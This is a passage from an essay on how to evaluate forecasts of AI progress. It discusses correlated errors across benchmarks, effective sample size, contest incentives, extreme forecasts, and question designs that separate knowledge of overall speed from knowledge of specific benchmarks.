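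Survey organizers could make this split possible for every respondent by asking for both today's value and the value at the end of the year. They should ask for today's value even when a published figure exists, because that figure may be old and respondents may know that it is. They should also record the published figure's date and how it was measured, so that an evaluator can later compare it with an outcome from the same source.

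Two mistakes can cancel out in the second number. A forecaster who started from $4.7bn and expected revenue to grow 6.5-fold would have forecast the 2025 outcome almost perfectly, even though her starting point was far too low and her growth factor far too high. With both numbers on record, an evaluator would find a starting error of 0.31 and a growth error of −0.31. Over many questions, the evaluator could use the two sets of errors to tell whether a forecaster's advantage comes from knowing the present or from anticipating growth, as economists wanted to do for the Federal Reserve's staff.

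## Many questions driven by one trend: how much evidence a record holds

Collecting errors over many questions helps an evaluator only if the errors are at least partly independent. If AI as a whole advances faster than the trend in a given year, a forecaster who expected slower progress will make forecasts that are too low on most benchmarks, and twenty questions about that year may provide little more evidence than one.

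### Effective sample size

Suppose a forecaster's errors on n questions all have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of her average error is then

σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the errors were independent, it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give the same variance as the n correlated ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

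If the correlation between errors, ρ, is assumed to be 0.7, five benchmarks provide as much evidence as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent ones. Adding fifteen more benchmarks raises this effective number only to 1.4, and it can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 5 questions | 20 questions | 100 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
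| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, and her forecasts on 20 questions about one year were 6 points too low on average. If the errors were independent, the standard error of that average would be 2.2 points, and she would seem to have a clear tendency to underestimate progress. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.7, the standard error would be 8.5 points, and one unusual year could easily explain the miss.

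The formula applies to averages over questions, not to comparisons between them, where a shared error cancels. Twenty questions from one year can therefore provide up to 19 independent observations of whether a forecaster knows which benchmarks will do best, but only one of whether she knows how fast AI as a whole will progress.

### Measured correlations between benchmarks

The correlation of 0.7 between forecast errors is an assumption. Measuring it would require forecasts of the same benchmarks over many years. Researchers have instead measured how scores correlate across models, which shows whether a model that does well on one benchmark also does well on others.

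Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores of 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Across eight benchmarks with enough shared results, the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.82. Like psychologists who study general intelligence, Krakauer also calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If every pair of n benchmarks has about the same correlation ρ, this component's share of the variation is about [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. One divided by the share is the effective number of independent benchmarks.

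Several other papers report such shares. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) covers 77 open models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) covers recent leading models. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) uses 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world.

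| Source | Share of the first component | Effective number of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* | nearly 80% | 1.3 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 75% | 1.3 |
| *One Capability or Many?* | 79.4% | 1.3 |
| Krakauer, five benchmarks | 90% | 1.1 |
| Krakauer, after removing a time trend | 77% | 1.3 |
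| *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* | 55.2% | 1.8 |

These numbers can't simply replace the correlation between forecast errors, because later models tend to score higher on every benchmark. This shared trend raises the correlation between scores, but a forecaster who knew the trend would have expected it. To remove the trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and correlated the residuals. For five benchmarks with complete results for 19 models, the average correlation was 0.71. He compares this with his earlier 0.82, but that figure came from a different set of benchmarks. For these five, the component's 90% share implies an average correlation of about 0.87 before the trend is removed.

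The 0.71 is closer to what an evaluator needs, because the errors of a trend forecast are also departures from a trend. But Krakauer's data also include weak models. A weak model falls below the trend on every benchmark, which raises the correlation without affecting the best score, which is what forecasters usually predict. The correlation between a forecaster's errors on different questions could therefore be well below 0.7. It also depends on the forecaster, since someone who correctly predicts the shared departure from the trend has only question-specific errors left.

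The correlation between benchmarks may also have fallen. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it averaged 0.90 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among models from the next six months, and 0.43 among models from the period after that, when reasoning models arrived. A drop from 0.90 to 0.43 would raise the effective number of benchmarks from 1.1 to 1.7, but the 0.43 is based on only four models.

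When Krakauer removed the first component, the average correlation on the five benchmarks was −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialization beneath a general ability, but the average is weak evidence because removing a nearly equal-weighted combination from five series forces the remainders to add up to about zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative, and they show that even question-specific departures tend to come in groups. The correlation between remainders was 0.59 for competition mathematics and PhD-level science, 0.53 for school arithmetic and short programming tasks, and −0.80 for school arithmetic and PhD-level science.

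Epoch AI notes that in the 2025 survey, scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld were quite correlated with those on the other three benchmarks. Yet the median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench. The question-specific errors were clearly large, but we can't tell from one year how much the common error varies from year to year.

### The always-bullish forecaster

Suppose four people forecast 20 benchmarks in a fast year and another 20 in a slow one. Scores end an average of 10 points above trend in the fast year and 10 below it in the slow year. In each year, half the benchmarks finish 4 points higher relative to trend than that year's average, and half finish 4 points lower.

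For every benchmark, Hugo again forecasts 10 points above the trend, Nora forecasts 10 points below it, and Anna forecasts the trend itself. Carla again knows only which benchmarks will do relatively well, so she adds 4 points to the trend for those and subtracts 4 for the rest. The table gives each person's typical error, the square root of the average squared error.

| Forecaster | Fast year | Slow year | Both years |
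|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 4.0 | 20.4 | 14.7 |
| Carla | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Anna | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Nora | 20.4 | 4.0 | 14.7 |

Hugo wins the fast year and comes last in the slow one. Carla, the only one with any knowledge of the individual benchmarks, wins neither year but has the best record over both. Asking 2,000 questions a year instead of 20 would not change any number in the table.

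A contest that rewards only the winner can also tempt people to forecast like Hugo when they don't share his views. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues show why with a long series of coin flips. A hidden fair coin first determines whether every later flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. An honest forecaster who can't see the hidden coin says 50% each time and gets an average logarithmic score of −0.69 (higher is better). Someone who always says two-thirds can expect an average of −0.64 if the flips favor heads and −0.87 if they favor tails.

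The average of those two scores is about −0.75, so honesty still gives the best expected score. But if there are many flips, an honest forecaster almost never wins the contest, because someone who bet on the right bias will score higher. The person who always says two-thirds has about a 50% chance of winning. The paper quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to structuring answers to maximize the chance of winning. In AI surveys, the overall speed of progress that year plays the role of the coin's hidden bias.

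### Extreme successes as a sign of poor judgment

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct forecast that almost nobody else made can be evidence of poor judgment, although it seems like better evidence of skill than a good average score. They used forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's survey of about 50 economists between July 2002 and July 2005. Keohane (2011) explains in *That guy who called the big one?* that Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast.

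*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. That economist's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came first for 2005 after correctly predicting high inflation. He had visited a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans and concluded that people had money to spend. In the two preceding periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

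This is because people who overreact to evidence make more extreme forecasts, and some of those come true. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each forecaster sees a clue equal to the outcome's distance from the average plus random noise with the same standard deviation. The best forecast of that distance is half the clue, but a careless forecaster uses the whole clue.

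If "extreme" means more than 2 above the average, the careless forecaster will make about 79 extreme forecasts in 1,000, and 14 will come true. The careful one will make only two, and one will come true. The careless forecaster therefore has many more impressive successes, even though her typical error is larger (1.0, compared with 0.7). An evaluator can tell them apart by also counting the extreme forecasts that failed.

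Denrell goes further and says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. That is reasonable if all forecasters have equally good information, but a forecaster with better information would also make more extreme forecasts, and more of them would be right. The evidence is also limited. A writer on the blog Daily Speculations objected that the study used only three years of data, and three years of forecasts about one economy contain few independent surprises.

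Applying the result to AI also requires care, because "extreme" here means far from what other forecasters expect. When most forecasters expect too little progress, as they did in the 2022 tournament, a forecast that looks bold beside theirs may only extend the trend.

### Forecasts that do well until they fail

Cautious forecasters can also benefit from a run of similar years. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that predicting no change may work well until it suddenly fails. If a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, the average wait is 50 years. Until one starts, people who say 0% have a better record than people who correctly say 2%.

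The Brier score hardly corrects this even after the pandemic. In each quiet year, the 2% forecast receives a penalty of 0.0004 and the 0% forecast receives none. If the pandemic comes in the fiftieth year, their total penalties are 0.98 and 1.00, a very small difference for such an important mistake. The logarithmic score gives the 0% forecast an infinite penalty, but only once the pandemic has happened.

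A forecaster who extends the AI trend every year and assigns no probability to a break benefits in the same way as long as growth stays steady.

### When a view on overall speed deserves credit

A bullish forecaster could object that governments and companies most need to know the overall speed of AI progress, so a test that removes it discards her most valuable knowledge. She is right that the overall speed is important. If departures from the trend have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, the common departure accounts for 70% of their variance, so predicting it perfectly would remove more error than perfectly predicting the differences between benchmarks.

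But one fast year is not enough to show that she has this knowledge. Someone who guesses at random whether each year will be faster or slower than the trend has a 1 in 32 chance of being right five years in a row. If all 421 people who took the 2025 survey guessed this way, about 13 would be right all five times. If all five years were fast, everyone who is always bullish would be right too. Her record is therefore much more convincing if it includes slow years and she changed her forecast before they began.

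Her reasons can provide further evidence sooner. If she expects faster progress because companies will train models to reason at length, she should also expect scores in difficult mathematics and science to rise further above their trends than scores on general knowledge. A correct forecast of this pattern, recorded in advance, would support her explanation as well as her view of the overall speed. She could also forecast the growth of computing power or spending that she thinks will cause the change. A correct forecast for AI as a whole would mean less if both its supposed causes and its expected pattern across benchmarks turned out to be wrong.

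### Counting periods instead of questions

An evaluator can avoid overstating the evidence by resampling whole periods instead of individual questions. For example, a forecaster answers 20 questions in each of four years, and her average lead over the trend forecast in those years is 3, −1, 2 and 4 points, or 2 points overall. If her leads on individual questions have a standard deviation of 6 points, treating all 80 as independent gives a standard error of 0.67 points and a p-value of 0.004. Treating each year as one observation gives a standard error of 1.08 points and a p-value of 0.16.

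To resample a four-year record by period, the evaluator draws four years at random, with repetition allowed, keeps all the questions from each and recalculates the average lead. She does this many times to see how much the lead varies. Under this method, most records on AI will be inconclusive. Four years allow only 35 different combinations, so even the estimate of uncertainty is rough. Metaculus resampled individual questions when it reviewed its AI record, so it may have been too confident in ruling out luck.

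More evaluation periods would help, especially if they include a break in the trend. Paleka and colleagues add that each period needs its own forecast date as well as its own outcomes. Unexpectedly fast or slow progress in 2025 affects the accuracy of forecasts made in January 2025 for both the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. It doesn't affect a forecast made in January 2026 for the end of that year in the same way, because the forecaster already knows what happened in 2025.

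This takes years, during which benchmarks saturate and forecasters drop out. If those with poor results are more likely to leave, the remaining records will look too good. Dividing each year into quarters produces more periods, but a new training method may affect several of them. If the common departures from the trend have a correlation of 0.5 between any two of four quarters, the four quarters provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent periods.

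### Questions on which the common departure cancels

A survey can also test for knowledge beyond the overall trend by including questions about which of two benchmarks will rise more. If faster overall progress adds the same amount to both, the difference between them doesn't change. The 2025 survey didn't include this question, but its median forecasts imply an answer for OSWorld and Cybench.

| | OSWorld | Cybench | OSWorld minus Cybench |
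|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 24.5% | 35% | |
| Gain implied by the median forecast | 35.5 points | 27 points | 8.5 points |
| Actual gain | 48.1 points | 47 points | 1.1 points |
| Actual gain minus forecast gain | 12.6 points | 20 points | −7.4 points |

The median forecasts implied that OSWorld would rise more, and it did rise 1.1 points more. If faster overall progress had added 5 points to both outcomes, the separate errors would have been 17.6 and 25 points, but the error in the difference would still have been 7.4.

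The result was so close that the choice of source or unit changes which benchmark rose more. With the OSWorld outcome that Epoch AI first published, 66.3%, Cybench would have risen 5.2 points more than OSWorld. Cybench also rose slightly more when measured in odds, which grew 8.5-fold for Cybench and 8.2-fold for OSWorld. A survey should therefore specify its units and sources in advance, and ask respondents how large the difference will be so that a near tie doesn't decide the whole score.

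The shared departure cancels out only if both benchmarks respond equally to overall progress. On an S-shaped curve, an improvement that raises a 50% score by 10 points might raise a 90% score by only about 3. Measuring gains in odds instead of percentage points largely corrects for this difference if the two curves are equally steep.

Anna can still answer a paired question by comparing the two trends. To prevent this, the organizer can add a handicap. If the trends imply that OSWorld will gain 10 points more than Cybench, the question becomes whether OSWorld will outgain Cybench by more than 10 points. The trends alone then give no reason to favor either answer.

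Similarly, which developer will have the best model at the end of the year depends much less on how fast AI progresses overall. It may depend heavily on release dates, though, since a developer can lead in December and fall behind in January.

Paired questions provide less evidence than their number suggests. Five benchmarks form ten pairs, but once an evaluator knows four suitable differences, she can calculate the other six. The groups that Krakauer found reduce the evidence further, because a comparison of science with arithmetic and one of mathematics with programming may both test the same judgment about reasoning models. The larger problem is that paired questions leave out how fast AI improves overall, so a forecaster could answer all of them correctly and still be badly wrong about when AI will reach an important level of capability.

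### Turning points and short-range questions

Questions about turning points test knowledge of overall speed more directly. For example, a survey could ask each year for the probability that an index of AI capability will grow at less than half its trend rate over the next twelve months. Anna can't estimate this from her trend line, although she could use the frequency of past slowdowns.

The evaluator must score every year, including those without a break. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Suppose a break occurs in one year out of ten. A forecaster who gives it a 90% chance every year has a Brier score of 0.01 in the year of the break (lower is better) but averages 0.73 over the decade. One who gives it a 10% chance every year scores 0.81 in the year of the break but averages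 0.09.

The disadvantage is that breaks in the trend are rare. A forecaster who always gives a 10% chance of a break shows only that she knows roughly how often breaks happen. To find out whether she can tell when one is coming, an evaluator may need decades of forecasts, or similar questions about other technologies.

Short-range questions produce results much sooner. A monthly survey could ask for the best published score four weeks later, or for a company's current revenue before the company publishes it. If overall progress runs 10 points a year faster than the trend, that adds only 0.8 points in a month, so the answers depend more on knowing the current results and which models are about to come out. Twelve rounds a year are possible, although one major release can still affect every question in a round.

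Such questions mainly reward following the news closely or having inside information, which may not help with forecasts several years ahead. Sempere warns that assuming things will change more slowly than expected is a good habit for short-range forecasts but may be a bad one for longer ones. He considers both his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, and the forecasters chosen for the 2022 tournament good at short-range forecasting, but Samotsvety was relatively bullish about AI and the tournament forecasters were more bearish.
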